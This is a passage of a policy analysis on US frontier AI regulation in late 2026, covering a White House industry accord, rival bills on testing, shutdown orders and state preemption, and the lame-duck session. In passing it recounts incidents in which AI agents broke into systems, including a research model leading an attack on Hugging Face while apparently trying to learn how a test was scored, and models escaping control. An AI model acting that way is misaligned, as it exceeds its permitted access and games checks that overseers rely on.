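While the Senate was declining to take up the bill, Trump, Johnson and several cabinet members had lunch at the White House with AI executives. Later that day the White House released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it, two weeks after calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai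 for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
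- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices.

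On paper, the accord goes further than Warner's bill in some ways. Its first layer covers training, so it could apply to a research model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's access duty probably would not cover such a model. The accord also calls for outside audits, which Roll Call does not list among the bill's duties. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step and said it should give people more confidence in the technology, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

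The accord's outside auditor would check a company's controls against the company's own intentions. If a company decided that a hacking test did not need monitoring software, the auditor could still find that its controls were operating as intended. The terms that The Tribune quotes set no minimum standard for the controls, no deadline for putting them in place and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. They also do not give the government access to a model or require incident reports to any agency.

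Zuckerberg also wrote that the leaders of every major American lab had signed up, which seems overstated. Jeff Bezos of Amazon was at the lunch, but neither The Tribune nor Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists Amazon as a signatory. On 1 December Bezos unveiled Ergo, an Amazon model that anyone can download, modify and build into commercial products (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Amazon may well have similar checks, but it had not publicly committed to these.

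Both reports call the accord "morally binding", meaning that it has no legal force of its own. A company that ignored it would break no statute and face no set penalty. Other laws might still give it a little force. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating AI companies and in October subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If a company told customers about audits it had never carried out, the commission could presumably treat this as deception. It would have much less basis for acting against a company that adopted weak controls and described them honestly.

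The accord left room for legislation, stating that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Having signed it, Trump would find it awkward to reject every binding rule on principle. But "these steps" refers to the four layers of company controls and audits. The signatories did not endorse the main elements of Warner's bill, which are a government board, standards written by officials and mandatory access before release.

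### Whether companies will restrain themselves

When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Schatz had ruled out that answer to his own question on the floor by saying that he was asking about companies with a great deal of money at stake, not about any individual chief executive or board.

An example with invented figures shows how his argument works. Suppose a company can add $2 billion to its value by releasing a model before it has finished testing, but doing so carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the world $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society loses more than the company gains. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that, and their expected loss is only $1 billion, which is less than the $2 billion gain.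 Honest executives who acted strictly for their shareholders would release the model early.

For smaller accidents, however, self-interest can give a company the right incentive, provided that it estimates the risk correctly and cannot avoid paying for the damage. If the accident would cost $500 billion and the company had to pay for all of it, the company's expected loss would be $500 million, the same as society's. Schatz's argument is therefore strongest for the catastrophes that Cruz also wanted to prevent, and weaker for the limited break-ins that had actually happened.

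A planned share offering can also make a company more cautious, because it has to tell investors about serious risks and a scandal just before the sale could cost it billions. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company already had publicly traded shares, so they faced no pressure from a coming IPO. Their shareholders still wanted profits, which was the other half of Schatz's question.

Some companies did restrain themselves. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Schatz spoke. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) noted in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pledged to slow development. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Anthropic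 had by then filed a confidential draft for a stock listing, so its decision counts against any claim that a company seeking a listing will never slow down.

The 14-day wait also restricts internal use, which the access duty in Warner's bill would probably not restrict. This supports one of the better arguments for self-regulation, which is that engineers know where the risks arise and can change a rule within days, while Congress had not passed a bill after a summer of incidents. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, although he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

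On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI wrote that shared safety standards were essential because more cautious companies would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. Brockman had signed the White House accord two months earlier. Their argument for common rules is better than Schatz's because it does not depend on greed or an approaching IPO. Even a company that sincerely wants to wait six weeks may decide not to if a rival will use that time to take its customers.

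The signatories could set common rules without the government, either by agreeing on them at their regular meetings or by setting up an industry body with the power to punish members. But antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. A private body would also have no authority over a company that refused to join, while a federal standard would bind Amazon as well as Anthropic.

The summer's record on voluntary disclosure is also discouraging, since Google and OpenAI were both slow to reveal some of their models' break-ins. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI, the coalition granted that companies had made progress on voluntary agreements but objected that these cover only what the companies allow. Many of the failures look more like poor judgement than a choice of profit over safety, since OpenAI's managers did not realise how serious the early warnings were. Outside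 inspectors with a legal right of access could have helped in either case, if they understood the warnings better than the managers did.

None of this shows that the AI Safety Board was the right way to make the rules binding. Congress could instead write the accord's four layers into law. Auditors would then have a legal right to examine a company's controls, but each company would still choose those controls unless the law also set minimum standards.

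## Rival federal proposals and who could stop a model

Congress already had other proposals for binding rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938) on 29 September 2025, a year before Warner's request on the Senate floor. In July 2026, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, and Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act there.

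Three more proposals had not become bills. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating an unpublished draft. Maria Cantwell released a framework, a list of aims without legislative text, on 7 October. Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a draft called the AEGIS Act, which Politico published on 16 October.

| Proposal | Who checks a model | When | Who could halt it | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
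| Warner–Schatz–Kim bill | AI Safety Board in Commerce | At least 45 days before release | No separate power reported | No override reported |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Before deployment, with no fixed period | Nobody, if the developer cooperates with testing | No override |
| FRONTIER Act | Private assessors licensed by Commerce | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | Commerce secretary, by temporary order | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |
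| AI Kill Switch Act | No routine check reported | In certain emergencies | Homeland Security | No override reported |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Commerce, with government auditors | When the Commerce secretary asks | The government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides laws on certain risks |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | Continuously, with an audit before release | An auditor, by withholding approval | Unclear |
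| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Periodically | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides rules on transparency, audits and incident reports |

### Who would check a model, and when

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would give the job to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories design nuclear weapons and are used to classified work. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's July bill.

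However, the developer would only have to cooperate. The department would send it a formal report on the risks, but the developer could release the system even if the report found serious ones. The bill also doesn't set how long the tests would last, so a company that had handed over everything could perhaps release its model before the tests were finished.

The duty to cooperate seems to start well before release. The bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, so the department might be able to demand records about a model that nobody outside the company had used. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would have to propose ways to control its development, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed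 it.

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private firms. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes it as an updated version of the Commerce-related parts of the June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but places more duties on larger companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires an outside assessor only for developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors. This official could raise the thresholds for computing power and company size but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

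An assessor would have to judge whether, given a company's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This is partly a moral judgement, because it requires deciding how much medical progress, for example, would justify a small chance of mass death. The bill doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same model without either making a technical mistake.

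The largest developers might also go a long time before their first assessment. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a developer would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. If the law took effect on 1 March 2027 and Commerce issued the first licence the day the rules were due, a developer could wait until 28 August 2028 to hire one.

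Anthropic's draft also relies on private evaluators, but they would only have to register with Commerce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Critics also disliked that developers could pay their own evaluators, but developers would hire their own assessors under the FRONTIER Act too. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act's assessors would need a licence, which they could lose if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the advice.

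This threat matters more because the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed assessors from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Immunity might persuade more firms to enter a risky business, but it would also give assessors less reason to be careful.

Cantwell's framework is the strictest about timing. NIST would write enforceable standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The standards would cover agents that escape their test environments and AI that improves itself, with separate rules for open-source models. The audit requirement is an approval step, although a private auditor might give the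 approval.

At a hearing that summer, Cantwell had argued that federal agencies and the national laboratories must lead the testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Her October framework still includes government experts but adds independent ones. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to give testers and auditors the access needed to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. Cantwell also wanted a hotline to China for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War link with Moscow.

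The main dispute in the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks was also over who would run the tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. By mid-September, the negotiators were considering letting the Commerce secretary demand proof of a company's precautions and send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

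### Warner's complaint about the Senate draft

Semafor reported on 10 September that people following the talks thought the negotiators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027, and AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. But the bill was in trouble before Warner criticised it. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 9 September, Cantwell posted on X about her concerns with the talks (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

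A week later, Warner complained that "a lot of" the draft dealt with reporting incidents after they happened. This is surprising, because Reuters reported that the proposal would let the government block a release and inspect a company's products. Warner may have read a different version, since the text was still changing, and "a lot of" still allows for some earlier checks.

The complaint makes more sense given the draft's central idea, a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. In an ordinary negligence case, a court decides whether a company met that duty after somebody has been hurt. Fear of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful in advance, but nobody has to inspect their precautions before an accident.

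The Commerce secretary's power to ask for proof could turn the duty into an earlier check if the secretary used it often enough. Asking every developer for evidence before each major release would do much of what Warner wanted, but his complaint would hold if the secretary acted only after a scandal. Warner's own bill would not depend on the secretary's discretion, because it would make access automatic 45 days before release.

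The meaning of "reasonable" is also unclear, and Reuters could not find out how the negotiators meant to define it. A company might argue, as it could under a vague safety plan, that leaving monitoring software off during a hacking test was reasonable. A written standard requiring monitoring would settle the question in advance, whereas a general duty would leave an official or a judge to decide it afterward.

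A duty of care has one advantage over Warner's approach, which is that it applies to dangers nobody has written a rule about. It would not have to wait for a board to learn about swarms of agents. The two could work together, with the general duty covering whatever the standards missed.

### Who could halt a dangerous model

In the earlier example, testers find on 20 February that a model due for release on 1 March 2027 gives reliable help with making a biological weapon. This time the developer disputes the result and intends to release the model anyway.

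If the FRONTIER Act were in force, the Commerce secretary could issue a provisional order that same day. The secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too close to allow it. The order would expire by 6 April, 45 days after the developer received it. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, and the department would then have to show adequate evidence. To keep the model off the market after 6 April, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

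These orders could stop a company from developing a model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it. So they could have applied to the OpenAI research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, if Commerce had known about the model and the danger had been great enough. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

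The bill gives courts a much smaller role at the start. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the secretary let the provisional order expire instead, the company could lose six weeks of sales without a judge examining the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

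Anthropic's draft reverses this sequence. Commerce would have to persuade a judge of the same court before it could stop a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but officials would need to have their evidence ready. If the judge refused before 1 March, the developer could release the model on schedule.

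The Senate negotiators were considering a third arrangement, in which the government could block a release and companies could then challenge the decision in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. They had not settled how strong the blocking power would be. The plan seems to have allowed an early court challenge, unlike the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which fits Cruz's later demand on the Senate floor for a role for independent judges.

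The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in this example. It would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down or restrict a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. CISA would write the rules on which models and incidents counted, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A model that answers a terrorist's questions is still under its developer's control, so Homeland Security could act only if CISA's rules covered that kind of incident. The bill is better suited to agents running out of control on other people's computers.

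The bill also addresses whether a company can obey an order to shut down, which the other proposals mostly take for granted. Companies without a working shutdown switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and those that defied a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the bill because no existing law guarantees that a company can shut down a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September was a later example of the problem he described.

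The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could not stop the release if the developer had cooperated with the Energy Department. Cantwell's framework could stop it if NIST's standards covered biological weapons, because the model would then fail its audit.

### One power that would exclude the others

The FRONTIER Act would also make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. Another law could authorise such action only if it expressly referred to this part of the Act.

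This conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills and the kill switch bill contained no cross-reference to this one, a company could argue that Homeland Security had no power to shut down its model in the worst emergencies, though the department might still be able to act against lesser dangers. Adding a short cross-reference would fix this, but the sponsors would first have to agree on which department should be in charge.

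The clause answers part of Warner's criticism of the June directive against Anthropic, since officials could no longer respond to a catastrophic danger by using a law written for another purpose. But it applies only to actions that rest wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could cite a smaller security problem and use export controls as before. A developer would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was not the real one.

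Anthropic's draft appears to go further, because it would bar every other agency and official from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. This provision drew the sharpest criticism of the draft, from Hashim (2026), who argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. In June, Commerce got Anthropic's models switched off within hours. Under the draft, it would have needed a judge's agreement and evidence of a much larger danger than a narrow jailbreak.

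Someone who thought the June directive was a mistake would see this as a merit of the draft. Anthropic had a commercial interest in preventing a repeat, but the public also has an interest in keeping an administration from punishing a company it dislikes. Bullock granted this point in a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, observing that the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers and broad rule-making provisions are also the ones a hostile president could most easily abuse. The objection to Anthropic's solution is that some of its protections against bad orders would also make justified orders harder to issue.

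### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

These numbers refer to harm that could happen, so officials would not have to wait for 50 casualties. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident disclosed by the leading companies had caused damage on this scale. That leaves open whether any of them could have. The agents at Hugging Face did little harm, but Commerce might have argued that hundreds of cooperating agents loose on the internet created a material risk of a billion-dollar accident. OpenAI would have replied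 that the agents were only trying to learn how a test was scored.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same two figures, so critics who preferred that bill could not consistently object to the figures alone, but they could object to combining them with a requirement for a judge's approval. The figures come from California's law, where they help determine which risks a developer has to assess and disclose. A high threshold does less damage there because it only means that developers have less to disclose. When the same threshold limits emergency powers, the government may be unable to act against a model that could injure 40 people.

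*Congress moves at tech pace* similarly criticizes the FRONTIER Act for letting officials learn about many dangers but act only on very large ones. A developer would have to report a model that escaped its control without hurting anyone, but Commerce could suspend the model only if it also posed a catastrophic risk. The reports could still help officials build a case before a larger incident.

The two texts may differ more over the word "imminent" than over their numbers. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model that can help people build biological weapons arguably creates a present risk as soon as it is available, even if nobody builds one for two years. If a judge applying Anthropic's draft took "imminent" to mean that an attack must be close, the government would lose that case. Neither text states how likely the harm must be.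 A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 1,000 lives, but a court could reasonably doubt that such an unlikely event was foreseeable and imminent.

Anthropic defended the draft on 16 October as a way to let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Two days later, after strong criticism, Anthony Cimino, the head of its federal affairs team, promised that the company would reconsider the risk thresholds, clarify how the government could block a model, and propose rules to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026).

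Cimino said the aim was to let Commerce ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. That test could be considerably easier to meet than the one in the leaked text, because officials would have to show what the model could do and how weak its safeguards were, but not necessarily predict a particular disaster. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz argued that Cimino was correcting details without acknowledging the central mistake of offering Congress a weak bill when stronger ones seemed possible.

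Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry", and the California state senator Scott Wiener thought it did too little for public safety. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned instead that a low threshold for counting as a frontier developer could burden much of Silicon Valley and hurt startups. Anthropic based the draft on its June framework, which covered developers only if they built very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the draft kept those limits, it would have covered few startups.

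### What would happen to state law

Congress can choose which state laws to override based on the duties they impose or the dangers they address. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft go by duty, and would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting while leaving states free to protect children, among other things. Senate negotiators were considering a proposal that goes by danger, and would stop states from enforcing laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

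A state law requiring AI companies to install a shutdown switch would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it is not about disclosure, audits or reporting. But the Senate draft might override it if the state passed it to prevent catastrophes. Cimino said Anthropic would revise its own text to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He wanted any preemption to be "scalpel-like".

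The FRONTIER Act's override covers a narrower subject than the three-year suspension in the June draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but it has no expiry date. In return for losing their own rules, states would help enforce the federal ones. Their attorneys general could request companies' reports and sue for the same fines the federal government could seek.

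On several points, the federal duties would be at least as strict as the state duties they replaced. The 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than California's usual one, and large developers would still need an annual audit, as they do in Illinois. But the bill doesn't delay the override, while it gives developers a year to publish their safety frameworks and get their first audit. As written, it could override state requirements months before the federal ones began.

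The bill forbids state laws that impose "new" obligations on developers, and a court might read "new" as sparing laws already in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. It would be safer to keep each state rule in force until its federal equivalent took effect.

The 16 September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published, rejected the idea of a federal ceiling. Twenty organisations signed it, including Common Cause, Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, as did five individuals, among them Alex Bores and the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Their minimum requirements also included binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation, and they thought whistleblower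 protection and further safeguards for children deserved attention.

None of the published proposals clearly meets all these demands. Cantwell's framework comes closest on standards and audits, but its position on state law is unclear. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves state law in place and requires government testing, but it would not set a safety standard that models must meet. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on standards because it sets binding minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, but it fails the demand on state law. The letter did not ask for an emergency power to halt a model, although most of the rival proposals contain one. Its signatories may have expected enforceable standards to include the power to keep an unsafe model off the market.

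Anthropic had also written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Cimino repeated the principle in October, so much of the dispute between the company and its critics was over whether the company's draft was strong enough to justify limiting that authority.

### Disputes over substance and disputes over power

Many of these arguments would remain even if everyone agreed on which agency to trust. Cantwell would keep a model off the market until it passed an audit, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would allow its release after testing, even if it failed. The FRONTIER Act could cover a model inside the company, but the access duty in Warner's bill probably could not. These differences affect what developers must do and which accidents the law could prevent.

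The choice of department is more often about power than expertise. If Commerce ran the testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, developers would still have to hand over the same code and weights and would face the same fine. Expertise matters somewhat, since the Energy Department knows most about nuclear weapons and CISA about attacks on computer networks, but a single agency could borrow specialists from the others. Cruz's committee oversees Commerce, so he and Cantwell also had an institutional reason to want the work there. Cruz still objected to the authority Warner's bill would give the department.

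The dispute over whether government testers or private assessors should do the testing is harder to classify. Private firms could pay higher salaries and expand faster, but they would depend on the companies they examined for income. Government testers would not have that dependence, but they would answer to an administration that might favour some companies. Moving the job from one group to the other could change the test results even if the written duties stayed the same.

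The role of judges determines who bears the risk while the facts are uncertain. If Commerce can act first, a mistaken order costs the developer several weeks of sales, whereas if it has to convince a judge first, a mistaken refusal by the judge leaves the public exposed to the model. Congress could divide the risk by letting Commerce suspend a model at once but requiring it to persuade a judge within ten days to extend the suspension. This would be faster than Anthropic's draft and would give companies an earlier court hearing than the FRONTIER Act.

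Incident reporting causes much less disagreement. Warner's bill, the FRONTIER Act, Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft all make it mandatory. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw signs that reporting and kill switches might each attract large majorities in Congress. That helps explain why negotiators might put reporting at the centre of a compromise, and why Warner worried that they would stop there.

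Some Republicans doubted that Congress should impose new rules at all. Roger Williams of Texas wanted to let the private sector compete first and avoid "too much government drama", The Straits Times reported. Ralph Norman of South Carolina accepted that voters wanted guardrails but said they would take a lot of time to work out. Trump said on 14 September that existing powers were adequate, an objection that would apply whether a new power went to Commerce, Energy or a judge.

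## From the October recess to December 2026

Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner promised to keep pushing the bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November. Belmore reported that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate, so his being in the minority does not by itself explain why the AI bill failed. In an interview Grube published on 5 October, Schatz called AI perhaps the most transformative technology in human history and argued that Congress needed to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened.

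The sponsors do not seem to have won much support during the recess. By early December there was no public sign of a new cosponsor, an outside endorsement, a companion bill in the House or a second request on the Senate floor. Some support may have gone unnoticed, because the bill's number was still unconfirmed and senators can add their names to a bill without announcing it. There was no public sign of organised opposition either, but AI companies had little reason to campaign against a bill that was not advancing.

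The bill attracted little attention. In October PYMNTS had presented it as the latest sign that AI regulation was gaining momentum in Congress, which may have been true of regulation in general. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), published by the law firm Crowell & Moring on 18 November, surveys the AI legislation likely to come up in the next Congress. It describes Warner's July package in its discussion of frontier models but omits the bill he had tried to pass in September. The coalition letter that ARI published does not count as an endorsement of the bill, because its signatories wrote to Senate leaders 13 days before Warner went to the floor.

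### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and, according to Lau and colleagues, a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House. From January they will decide which bills reach the floor, so Warner will no longer need unanimous consent to bring up his own.

Warner won a fourth term with 60.12 per cent of the vote to 39.62 for Bert Mizusawa, a retired Army major general, according to the unofficial count in Potomac Local's *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Virginia Democrat Mark Warner Wins Fourth Term in US 2026 Election* (2026) reports that his campaign centred on AI and household costs. But with a margin of almost 700,000 votes, he hardly needed Cruz's objection as a campaign issue. Warner has said this was his last campaign. His new term runs until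 January 2033, four years after Trump leaves office, so he can wait for another president if Trump refuses to sign.

AI may have mattered more to voters nationally than the September polls suggested. Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a survey two months earlier, AI had come last among 13 issues. But the exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so voters worried about electricity bills could have given the same answer as those worried about rogue agents.

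Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee's agenda. Maria Cantwell is in line to succeed him, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, and Schatz and Kim already sit on the committee. This helps the bill, but Cantwell released her own plan in October. The Senate Commerce Committee website presented the plan's six principles as ones that "must drive" action by Congress and the executive branch. One of them is an independent audit before release, which the Warner–Schatz–Kim bill is not known to require. Cantwell seems more likely to borrow from the bill than to advance it unchanged.

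Warner may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee. His bill would probably not go to that committee, but the committee writes the annual intelligence authorization, which he used in 2024 to get part of his first AI security bill into law. The chairmanship would also let him hold hearings on AI threats and question intelligence officials about them in private.

### The lame-duck session

Congress returned in November for its lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Republicans still controlled both chambers. Lawmakers had to fund the government by 11 December to avoid a shutdown. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* noted that few workdays remained for spending and policy bills.

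Even so, Congress passed a large bill that affects the AI industry. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act is meant to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, and it requires data centres to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need. It passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33 in November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. Shortage of time was therefore not the only obstacle to an AI safety law. Unlike Warner's bill, the permitting bill had the support of industry groups and labour unions, and Trump wanted to sign it.

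The other opportunity was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so members try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass on their own. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the future of this year's bill in mid-November as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over total spending and possible military action against Iran.

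By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chip exports. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The measures would do the following:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and try to stop Chinese companies from renting such chips abroad.
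- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or account for advanced chips after export.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips.

These are AI security measures in the sense that they could slow the development of powerful models in China, but they would not require any American developer to test a model, report an incident or give the government access. The negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December. It could still contain a smaller provision on AI safety, but there were no reports of one, or of Warner trying to add his bill.

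The chip bills also show what an attachment needs to succeed. They had been in preparation for months, and both parties' leaders in the House supported them. They gained momentum from a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. A year earlier, a campaign led by Nvidia and supported by the White House had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. A company or an administration that dislikes an attachment can often have it dropped in private talks before either chamber votes on the final text.

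In September, Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a House committee hearing on it in November. He thought leaders could then combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. But by the end of November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the Act, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, which made a December vote on their joint text very unlikely.

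### New plans in the House and state law

The July text would have overridden some state rules even where they were stricter than the federal ones. Trahan's rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, according to Politico's account, which Lau and colleagues summarised. The rewrite would also widen the duty to report incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for developers on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build their own successors with little help from people.

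If the new version keeps the old 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, it would replace California's usual 15-day deadline. But it would probably leave in place California's 24-hour deadline for imminent threats, so a developer would still have to follow two sets of rules. State and federal law would be harder to compare where the state law was stricter in one respect and looser in another. If a state demanded faster reports but defined incidents more narrowly, for example, a court would have to decide which law was stricter overall.

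Trahan has also circulated a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person. It would not override state law. The National Law Review expected most Democratic proposals to treat federal rules as a minimum and thought preemption had become far less likely. The lower chance of preemption takes some pressure off Schatz and Kim to trade away state laws, but it also removes something Republicans wanted in return for their votes. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had not agreed on preemption or on which core ideas should go into a final AI bill.

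Lau and colleagues reported the launch of a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. It is led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to help write bills and to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to investigate AI failures quickly, but it cannot compel companies to cooperate.

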